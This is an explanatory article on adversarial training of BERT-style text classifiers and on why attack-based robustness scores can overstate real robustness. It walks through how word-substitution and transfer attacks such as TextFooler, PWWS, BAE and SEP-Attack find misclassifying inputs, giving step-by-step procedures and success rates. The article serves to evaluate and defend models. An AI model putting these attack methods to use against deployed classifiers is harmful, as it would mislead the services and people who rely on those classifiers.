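# Adversarial training of language models and how to tell whether a robustness gain is real

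## What adversarial training is for and what its test scores mean

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters some of the model's inputs to cause mistakes, which the training then corrects. The method began in image recognition, but researchers now also apply it to language models, from text classifiers to the models behind search engines and chatbots. They usually test the trained model by running an automatic attack on it and counting how often the attack fails. A high score on this test can come from a robust model or a weak attack.

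### A classifier and a review it gets wrong

Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers, which assign a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews. Developers often start from BERT or DeBERTa, models that have already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text, and train them further on labelled examples of the task.

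Such a model splits a text into words or pieces of words and represents each piece by a vector of numbers, its embedding. Layers of computation turn the embeddings into one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. If a review gets a logit of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", softmax gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. The model predicts "negative" with 88% confidence, where confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts.

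In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a small classifier with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms. One sentence they used came from a standard set of film reviews: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The new sentence is still clearly negative, but the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive.

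The altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still give it the original label. Without the condition about the person, fooling a classifier would be trivial, because replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful" would count even though it ought to change the prediction. A program cannot consult a person at every step, so Jin and colleagues count an altered text if the prediction changes and an automatic measure of its similarity to the original stays above a set threshold. Such rules define the permitted alterations, but they only approximate what a human reader would accept.

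Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how a slight change to each number in the input would affect the model's error. HotFlip, which *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes as an early gradient-based attack on text, uses gradients to choose which characters or words to change. A black-box attacker can only send texts to the model and read its output, which is either a probability for each class or just the label. TextFooler uses the probabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

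### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a text and $y$ is its correct label. $D$ is the distribution that the texts and labels come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\theta$ is all the adjustable numbers in the model, about 110 million of them in the smaller version of BERT. $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and is usually minus the logarithm of that probability.

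Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first. The standard statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it for images. Adapted to text, it reads:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

$A(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the text $x$, and $x'$ is one of them. The label $y$ stays the same, which assumes that no permitted change alters the right answer. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the permitted version of a review on which the model has the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters so that even this version gets a low loss.

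In practice, the program takes a batch of training texts, searches for damaging versions of them, changes the parameters a little to reduce the loss on those versions, and moves on to the next batch. It has to keep searching because an alteration that fooled the model earlier may not work after the parameters change. The formula is appealing because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no permitted alteration would work, however an attacker found it. But this holds only for the true maximum, and training uses the worst version its search finds, which may be less damaging.

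That search is fairly easy for images, because a program can change every pixel by an invisible amount and use the gradient to choose the direction. Text is discrete, with nothing halfway between "contrived" and "engineered", so the program has to try whole substitutions, and the combinations multiply. A review with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has $6^{10}$ versions, about 60 million. According to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), this exponential growth is why simply adding altered texts to the training data does not prevent the errors that come from changing many words at once.

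Even a search that skips most combinations is slow. In the same work, a genetic attack, which breeds better alterations from earlier ones, took more than three hours on 1,000 reviews. TextFooler is more efficient, but against BERT Jin and colleagues still needed an average of 1,134 queries for each long review from the film site IMDB. At that rate, one pass through the 25,000 training reviews would take about 28 million queries, and training usually makes several passes. Developers therefore train against an approximation of the worst case. Some move the search into the embeddings, where small steps are possible again. Zhu and Rao (2023) write the inner maximum this way in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, as a small shift of limited size. A shifted embedding need not correspond to any real word, though. Other developers run a text attack once, before training,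 and add the altered texts to the training data.

Adversarial training is popular partly because of its early results on images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to make adversarial images in a single gradient step, which made the training fast enough to be practical. On handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced errors on ordinary digits. Mądry and colleagues then replaced the single step with a longer search and obtained networks that resisted a wide range of attacks.

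Adversarial training is also convenient because it changes what a model trains on and leaves the architecture alone, so a developer can apply it to almost any existing model. And it raises measured scores on text. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's adversarial examples to BERT's training data, the retrained model classified 18.7% of film reviews correctly under attack, up from 11.5% before retraining. Zhu and Rao report that researchers often regard the gradient-based form as the most effective defence. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) still includes the simpler recipe of mixing real and altered texts as a standard defence.

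### Three scores

Papers report the results in three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change each one. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors, so

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{adversarial accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

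*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports typical figures for a DeBERTa classifier without adversarial training. On film reviews, its clean accuracy was 88.96% and its adversarial accuracy under TextFooler was 17.82%. The attack's success rate is the 71.14-point drop divided by 88.96, or about 80%. Out of 1,000 reviews, the model would get about 890 right before the attack, and the attack would flip about 711 of those. Subtracting 17.82 from 100 gives 82%, which is wrong because it also counts reviews that the model misread before the attack.

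None of these numbers is enough on its own. A classifier that answers "negative" to everything has an attack success rate of zero, since no alteration can change its answer. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews, its adversarial accuracy is 50%, far above DeBERTa's 17.82%. Only its clean accuracy, also 50%, reveals the problem. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that small networks trained against a strong attack ended up predicting the same class for every input.

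Milder losses are more common. Adversarial training doesn't always lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, though Zhu and Rao write that it does. The digit results above are one counterexample. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports newer ones, in which adversarially trained search models often ranked ordinary passages slightly better after the training. Because the effect varies, a claim about robustness needs to include the clean accuracy.

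### What a failed attack leaves open

Clean accuracy is an ordinary statistical estimate. Test on more reviews and it settles near the true value. Adversarial accuracy behaves differently. The quantity of interest is the share of inputs that the model gets right in every permitted version, and an attack looks at only some of those versions. When it finds an error, the error is there for anyone to check. When it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have missed it. The measured figure can therefore equal the true one or exceed it, but never fall below it. In other words, adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on robustness against the permitted alterations. (A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound, for models that allow one.)

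Because this bias always runs in the same direction, more test data does not reduce it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack, and point out that a good score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

The size of the gap depends on how thoroughly the test searches for successful attacks. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single adversarially trained digit classifier with searches of increasing strength. It scored 95.6% against a one-step attack, 93.2% against a 40-step attack, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Other defences have lost much more. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defences for image classifiers, and under better attacks, two that had scored 75% dropped to below 10%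 and to zero. Their attacks did not meaningfully lower an adversarially trained network's score of 47%, which supports the method but doesn't guarantee that the next model will be robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can adapt to the particular attack it trained on, for example by hiding the gradients that the attack follows, so testing with the same attack is likely to overstate the network's robustness.

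Text models show the same pattern. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever, a model that picks out passages relevant to a search query, to resist misspellings and scrambled words. They then tested it with an attack that edits irrelevant passages until one ranks first. With the attack's standard search settings, it succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary retriever and 9% against the trained one. When the researchers allowed four times as many steps and tried more variants at each, the rates rose to almost 100% and 78%, which shrank the gain from 63 points to about 22. Some of the gain was real, since the attack needed an average of about 263 edits against the trained retriever and 63 against the ordinary one (failed attacks counted as 512).

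A reported gain is the difference between two upper bounds on robustness, one for each model, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. If the attack misses more errors in the trained model than in the untrained one, the reported gain is too large, and there may be no real gain.

Even with a large enough budget, a search may miss errors because it pursues the wrong target. Many attacks try to raise the loss, which is not quite the same as causing an error, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason why they tend to overestimate robustness. Suppose a news classifier chooses among three topics, and an attack tries two altered versions of an article. For the first, the classifier gives the right topic a probability of 40% and the others 30% each, so the loss is 0.92 and the prediction is still correct. For the second, it gives the right topic 45%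 and a wrong one 55%, so the loss is only 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that looks only for the highest loss would keep the first version and miss the error. Something in the model may also block the search. An attacker who works from gradients or probabilities needs to see the output change when the input changes, and in an extremely confident model it hardly does.

Unlike these faults, which all overstate robustness, invalid examples understate it. Jin and colleagues mention a task in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. If an attack swaps "kid" for "girl" in the second sentence and the model changes its answer, the model is right but is marked wrong. Enough such cases can push adversarial accuracy below the model's real robustness to changes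 that keep the meaning. The bound still holds for the alterations the rules permit, but some of those alterations change the meaning.

Stricter validity rules remove some valid examples as well as some invalid ones, so the score changes even though the model stays the same. Jin and colleagues measured an adversarial accuracy of 11.5% for BERT on film reviews with their similarity check and 6.2% without it.

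## How a word-substitution attack finds an error

TextFooler finds the words in a text that most affect the classifier's score, then replaces them one at a time until the prediction changes. It relies only on the probabilities that the classifier returns.

### TextFooler step by step

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "The plot is dull and predictable" a 94% probability of being negative and 6% of being positive (an invented example, with invented scores throughout). TextFooler deletes each word in turn, submits what remains and records the change in score. Jin and colleagues define the importance of the word in position $i$ as

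$$I_i = \begin{cases} P_y(X) - P_y(X_{\setminus i}) & \text{if the prediction stays } y \\ [P_y(X) - P_y(X_{\setminus i})] + [P_z(X_{\setminus i}) - P_z(X)] & \text{if it changes to } z \end{cases}$$

Here $P_y(X)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class $y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without the word. If the deletion alone changes the prediction, the word earns a bonus equal to the rise in the new class's probability. In the example, the deletions might give these results:

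| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 45% | 0.98 |
| predictable | 80% | 0.14 |
| plot | 93% | 0.01 |

Without "dull", the classifier labels the sentence positive, so the word's importance is (0.94 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.06) = 0.98. TextFooler also scores "the", "is" and "and" by deleting each in turn, but then drops them from the list because replacing them would ruin the grammar.

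TextFooler starts with "dull" and looks for replacements in a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words with a cosine above 0.7 and removes those that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining word into the sentence and discards it if the new sentence is too far from the old one, as measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector.

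Suppose three candidate replacements for "dull" remain. The classifier gives the sentence a 96% probability of being negative with "boring", 90% with "tedious" and 71% with "drab". None of them changes the prediction, so TextFooler chooses "drab", which lowers the probability most. If none of the three had lowered the probability below the 94% it had with "dull", TextFooler would have kept "dull".

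TextFooler next tries to replace "predictable" in the sentence, which now reads "The plot is drab and predictable". The probability of "negative" drops to 42% with "foreseeable" and 47% with "unsurprising", so either word makes the classifier answer "positive". When several replacements succeed, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, say "unsurprising", and stops. It has used 12 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the deletions and five for the replacements. If it had run out of words to replace first, the attack would have failed.

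TextFooler never goes back to an earlier word. "Tedious" might have worked better than "drab" in combination with some later replacement, but TextFooler doesn't test that combination. It can therefore fail on a sentence that has an adversarial example within the rules.

Both the ranking and the choice of replacement depend on small differences in the model's scores. The fall from 94% to 71% selects "drab" even though the prediction stays the same. If every deletion and replacement returned the same score, the ranking would be arbitrary and TextFooler would change nothing unless a single word happened to flip the prediction. Extreme confidence can block the attack in this way. Jin and colleagues measured the ranking's contribution by picking words at random instead, while changing the same share of words. BERT then classified 68.3% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% under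 the full attack. On news articles the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test examples from each of several datasets. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, while IMDB contains whole reviews. Yelp has reviews of businesses, AG News has short news items on four topics, and the fake-news dataset has articles to classify as real or fake.

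| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On MR the attack success rate was about 87%, and the attack changed about three words in a 20-word sentence. A long review has more words that the attack can try changing, and on IMDB it changed a much smaller share of the words. Older and simpler models did even worse than BERT. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, fell from 89.2% to zero on IMDB.

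The averages can hide differences between classes. In the fake-news task, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real. Someone spreading false stories would need the second kind of error, so the overall 19.3% probably overstates the danger they pose.

### How other attacks differ

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that builds every attack from four parts. A transformation proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a neighbour in the embedding space. Constraints reject unacceptable changes. A search method sets which changes to try and in what order, and a goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded. In TextFooler, the goal is to make the model predict any wrong class, and the search is greedy, so it takes the best option at each word and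 moves on. A researcher can replace one part and keep the rest, for instance by giving TextFooler a new goal to attack a translation system.

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database that groups synonyms. For names it uses another name of the same type, such as a different place, that is common in texts of the other classes. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, order the words by

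$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

$S_i$ is the word's saliency, the drop in the correct class's probability when a marker for an unknown word replaces it. $\Delta P_i$ is the drop when the word's best synonym replaces it. A word ranks high if the classifier relies on it and a damaging synonym exists. TextFooler ranks words only by reliance, so it may query the classifier about replacements for an important word that has no useful ones. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS cut accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% and changed 3.8% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone cut accuracy to 9.64% and changed 14.4% of the words. But PWWS picks each word's best synonym using the original text, so it doesn't account for how one replacement changes the effect of the next.

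Both methods can pick a synonym that doesn't fit the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", for example, a synonym list may offer "broke" for "poor" (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020). *BAE*, the attack from that paper, instead hides the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. BERT's 50 most likely words usually fit the grammar, but one of them may be "bad" when the original sentence is "the food was good", so BAE also checks sentence similarity and part of speech. Inserting words as well as replacing them makes BAE much stronger. On MR, a BERT classifier's accuracy was 44.05% when BAE only replaced words and 19.21% when it did both.

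*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible when BERT proposes replacements. If an attack hides "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the rest of the sentence favours "cat" over "dog". Leaving the word visible favours related words, and BERT can produce suggestions for every position in one pass. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

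The genetic attack, which Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, keeps a whole population of altered texts. In each round it changes some words, combines pairs of texts and favours those that lower the correct class's score most. Because it follows many versions at once, one poor choice doesn't doom it as it might a greedy search. The price is a large number of queries. Li and colleagues compared three attacks on the same BERT classifier for IMDB:

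| Attack | Adversarial accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |

The genetic attack's figure comes from only 50 reviews, so it is less precise, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. The attacks also had different rules about permitted words, so the table compares complete attacks and can't show which search is best.

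DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues (2018), misspells words instead of replacing them with synonyms. It ranks words by their effect on the score and then inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters, within a limit on the number of edits. The result is often a string the model has never seen. Ren and colleagues object that a spelling checker run before the classifier could easily remove such errors.

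| Attack | Source of replacements | Search | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym embeddings | Greedy, ranked by deletion | Class probabilities |
| PWWS | WordNet, names from other classes | Greedy, ranked by saliency and best synonym | Class probabilities |
| BAE | BERT, with the word hidden | Greedy, ranked by deletion | Class probabilities |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, with the word visible | Greedy, ranked by hiding each word | Logits |
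| Genetic attack | Synonym embeddings | Population of altered texts | Class probabilities |
| DeepWordBug | Character edits | Greedy, ranked by effect on the score | Class probabilities |

All six attacks need the model's scores but not its parameters. A model whose scores hardly change could therefore defeat all of them for the same reason, even though the attacks look varied.

### The same attack under different settings

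The same attack can be much stronger in one paper than in another. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on MR to 11.5%. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler on a BERT classifier they had trained themselves, using their own similarity threshold, accuracy fell only to 30.74%.

Many researchers run TextFooler through a ready-made recipe in TextAttack, whose settings follow the original program where it departs from the published description:

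- The minimum cosine between a word and its replacement is 0.5, where the paper gives 0.7. This admits looser synonyms.
- Nouns may replace verbs and the reverse, although the paper requires the same part of speech.
- The sentence-similarity threshold is 0.841, because the original program contained a slip. It was meant to divide the angle between two sentence vectors by π before subtracting it from 1, and to require at least 0.5. That would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees. Without the division, the limit was half a radian, or about 29 degrees, and 1 − 0.5/π is 0.841.
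- The similarity check looks at a window of 15 words and skips texts shorter than that. Since MR sentences average 20 words, some of them get no sentence check at all.
- The check compares each new version with the previous one and not with the original.

The last setting matters most, because a series of small changes to a sentence can add up to a large one. The paper's prose describes comparing each new version with the source sentence, but its pseudocode compares it with the latest version, as the library does. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, kept the same thresholds but compared every version with the original text. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

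Other recipes have changed too. To save time, TextAttack's current version of BERT-Attack considers 8 candidates per word by default, down from 48 in the paper. This makes it a weaker test of a defence than the attack Li and colleagues published. Researchers have to report the library version and settings along with the attack's name to make a result reproducible.

### Why the replacements work

The replacements tend to be rare words. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the words in TextFooler's swaps occurred in the training data. The median count fell from 736 for the original words to 18 for the replacements on AG News, and from 4,240 to 19 on Yelp. A classifier has little chance to learn what a word implies from so few examples.

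Rare word combinations matter as well. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks on three kinds of model. The average word frequency was lower than in the original text in 91% of the adversarial examples, and the average frequency of word pairs was lower in 94%. One attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in "will be impressed by". "Stunning" was the more common word in the training data, but the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occurred there. The researchers also swapped words at random, and models did worse when the swaps made a text's words or word sequences rarer rather than more common.

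But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, tried two attacks on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Both replaced randomly chosen words in IMDB reviews with WordNet synonyms. One picked the synonym at random, and the other picked the one that changed the model's score most. The replacements were about equally rare in both attacks, but accuracy was 87.3% with random synonyms and 41.5% with the selected ones. Common words often have rarer synonyms, so almost any synonym attack will introduce rarer words, but it still has to find the replacements that cause errors.

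Mozes and colleagues then reversed the process, replacing rare words with common ones of similar meaning. On reviews altered by PWWS, this raised accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. That fits the rarity explanation, although replacing any words might also raise accuracy by breaking up the combination the attack had selected. The attacks became much weaker when they could only use substitutes as frequent as the original words, but this also gave them fewer words to choose from.

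Some replacements are also more typical of a wrong class. Hauser and colleagues checked in which class of the AG News training data each word was relatively most common. This was the correct class for 60% of the words that PWWS removed but only 16% of the words it inserted, below the 25% expected by chance with four topics. BERT-Attack relies much less on rarity. On Yelp, its replacements lowered the median word count only from 4,521 to 3,398, and the attack still succeeded 93% of the time.

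People rely less on rare words than automatic attacks do when they write adversarial examples. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) measures the drop in word frequency as an effect size, the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the data. The effect size was 0.2 for people and at least 0.5 for four automatic attacks. A model that has learned to handle rare synonyms may therefore do well against TextFooler and still be vulnerable to a human attacker.

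### Attacks that do without the model's scores

A transfer attack takes adversarial examples found using one model and tries them on another. Early transfer attacks had modest success. When Jin and colleagues gave a convolutional network IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT, it still classified 84.1% of them correctly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, get much further by searching on four models at once. To attack BERT, they combine the scores of four other classifiers under several weightings. They argue that TextFooler's deletion test is unreliable because removing a word changes the context of all the others. SEP-Attack still uses deletions to decide the order in which it changes words, but it changes more words than the limit allows and then restores the original words that matter least. From the resulting texts, it picks ten whose effect survives small changes of wording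 and submits only those to the target. The only feedback it needs from the target is whether the predicted label changes.

With those ten tries, SEP-Attack fooled BERT on 70.2% of MR sentences, while TextFooler managed 47.1% with 100 queries. On IMDB the figures were 99.1% and 7.1%, but that comparison is unfair to TextFooler. An average IMDB review has more than 200 words, so TextFooler would use up its 100 queries deleting words before it replaced any. The results show that an attack can succeed with very few queries, but they don't show that TextFooler would fail with a normal budget.

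Liu and colleagues also attacked a BERT model adversarially trained with HotFlip. On AG News, the training cut SEP-Attack's success rate from 58.8% to 33.3%. TextFooler's rate, again with 100 queries, fell from 18.8% to 16.0%. A tester who used only TextFooler with that query limit would have seen little benefit from the training. On IMDB the benefit was smaller, and SEP-Attack still succeeded on 85.4% of the reviews.

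TextFooler also works on commercial services. In a test that drew on 100 Yelp reviews, it changed the answer of Google Cloud's sentiment classifier 75.3% of the time. A system can stop TextFooler by hiding its probabilities or returning nearly constant ones, but this doesn't protect it against examples found by attacking other models. Those examples work only if the system shares the other models' errors, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

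## Choosing how to train on adversarial text

To train a model against such attacks, a developer can replace words in real sentences, which takes many queries, or shift the embeddings, which is faster but mostly produces points that correspond to no word. The published scores for these methods date from 2019 to 2023, and newer models have replaced most of the classifiers involved, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how robust a current model would be.

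### Adding the results of one attack

The simplest method is to train a model normally, attack it on its own training texts, add the successful adversarial examples under their original labels, and train again. Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler and BERT. Adversarial accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler also had to change more of the words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR and 20.1% instead of 18.5% on SNLI. Jin and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and gave no clean accuracy for the retrained models, so the results don't show whether retraining made them less accurate on unaltered text.

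This method needs no gradients and no change to the training program. The attack takes the most computation, at about 1.5 million queries for MR's 9,000 training sentences.

The weakness is that the attack finds errors in the model as it was before retraining, so the examples soon go out of date. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) adversarially trained BERT on IMDB and tested it on reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT model. The trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler again on the trained model itself, the attack succeeded 66% of the time.

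Augmentation also keeps the original label, which may no longer fit the altered text. If TextFooler swaps "kid" for "girl" in an entailment task and this changes the correct label, retraining teaches the model a wrong answer.

### Attacking the model as it trains

Yoo and Qi's own method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), makes new adversarial examples before each pass through the training data. The model first trains for one pass on ordinary texts. A2T then shuffles the training texts and attacks the current model until it has enough successful examples to equal 20% of the training set. The model trains on the original and altered texts together, minimising

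$$L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x', y)$$

where $x'$ is the altered version of $x$. A2T repeats this twice more with the updated model. Attacking before every batch would be closer to the min-max formula, but word attacks often rely on other neural networks, which compete with the model for memory on the graphics processor.

A2T saves time in two ways. TextFooler's deletion ranking takes more than 200 queries for an average IMDB review. A2T gets its ranking from the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding $e_i$:

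$$I_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. A word scores high if a small change in its embedding would change the loss a lot, and one forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every word. A2T also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up 9 gigabytes of memory, with a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that needs about a tenth as much. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with the gradient ranking took 8,760, and A2T took 5,988.

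Yoo and Qi then attacked BERT classifiers with A2T and four other attacks. One of these, PSO, takes replacement words from the HowNet dictionary. The table lists each attack's success rate, first against the ordinary model and then against the A2T-trained one.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
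| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The training helped most against the attack it used. On IMDB it also helped against the other four, but on MR and SNLI most of them succeeded almost as often as before. The limits on the training attack, A2T, may partly explain this. According to the appendix of *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, A2T may change at most 10% of the words, which is two words in an average MR sentence, and it stops after 200 queries during training. TextFooler has no such limit on words, and it had up to 5,000 queries in the tests.

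With this training, clean accuracy rose slightly on three datasets (from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB, for example) and fell slightly on SNLI, from 90.29% to 90.16%.

Some of the gain on IMDB didn't depend on attacking the model. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on reviews that a program had paraphrased by translating them into German and back. That alone reduced A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, about a third of the reduction from A2T training. More adversarial examples didn't always help, since the 20% share gave a more robust model on IMDB than the larger shares they tried.

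The source of the replacement words mattered more. When the replacements came from BERT instead of a synonym list, clean accuracy on SNLI dropped to 87.87%, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's replacements are often likely in the sentence but change its meaning, and that the model therefore trains on wrong labels.

A faster attack can make new examples throughout training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution based Text Attacks*, argue that a model needs plenty of examples made against its current parameters. Their attack uses the gradient to choose the replacement as well as the word. It estimates how much the loss would rise if a synonym with vector $\hat{w}$ replaced a word with vector $w$:

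$$(\hat{w} - w) \cdot \nabla_w L$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose vectors had only two entries and the gradient for "dull" was (3, −1). If moving to "drab" changed the vector by (0.3, −0.1), the estimate would be 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If moving to "boring" changed it by (−0.1, −0.4), the estimate would be −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, so the attack would rank "drab" higher. It scores every synonym of every word this way, makes the single highest-scoring replacement, computes a new gradient and repeats until the prediction changes.

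The estimate assumes the loss changes in a straight line between the two words. If the loss curves, the chosen synonym may barely raise it, and the attack may miss a better one. In practice the attack was about as strong as PWWS and much faster. Making 200 altered news items took 8 seconds against a convolutional network, while PWWS took 122. Against an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order, the attack took 29 seconds and PWWS took almost eight hours.

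Wang and colleagues trained models on these examples and added a penalty for any difference between the logits of the original text and those of the altered one. The convolutional network's results on AG News were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 37.5% |
| Adversarial | 92.3% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial with the logit penalty | 91.8% | 88.0% |

The attack results come from only 200 texts, but the gains are far too large to be due to chance. The extra 11 points from the last step need more scrutiny, because word-substitution attacks choose replacements by how much they change the model's scores, and the penalty trains the model to keep those scores steady. The model may make fewer errors, or its errors may be harder for these attacks to find. Wang and colleagues also tested the network on texts altered to fool undefended models, and it got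 at least 88% of them right. This is only weak evidence of fewer errors, because the attacks that made those texts did not target the defended network.

Several variants of adversarial training that work well on images have also been tested on text. One of them, TRADES, is meant to balance clean and adversarial accuracy, but the network trained with it had 33.5% accuracy under the PWWS attack, no better than with ordinary training. Success on images is therefore a poor guide to what will work on text.

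### Shifting the embeddings

The gradient already shows which way to move an embedding to raise the loss, so a program can follow it and skip the search for words. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD (a misnomer here, since the program climbs). It writes the text's embeddings as a table of numbers $X$ and adds a shift $\delta$ of the same shape. Each step updates the shift:

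$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, X + \delta_t, y)$$

The bars stand for the size of a shift, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the gradient by its size leaves only its direction, so each step has length $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the shift inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$. If the radius is 1 and a step brings the shift to size 1.25, the projection multiplies every entry by 0.8. After $K$ steps, the model trains on the shifted embeddings with the original label.

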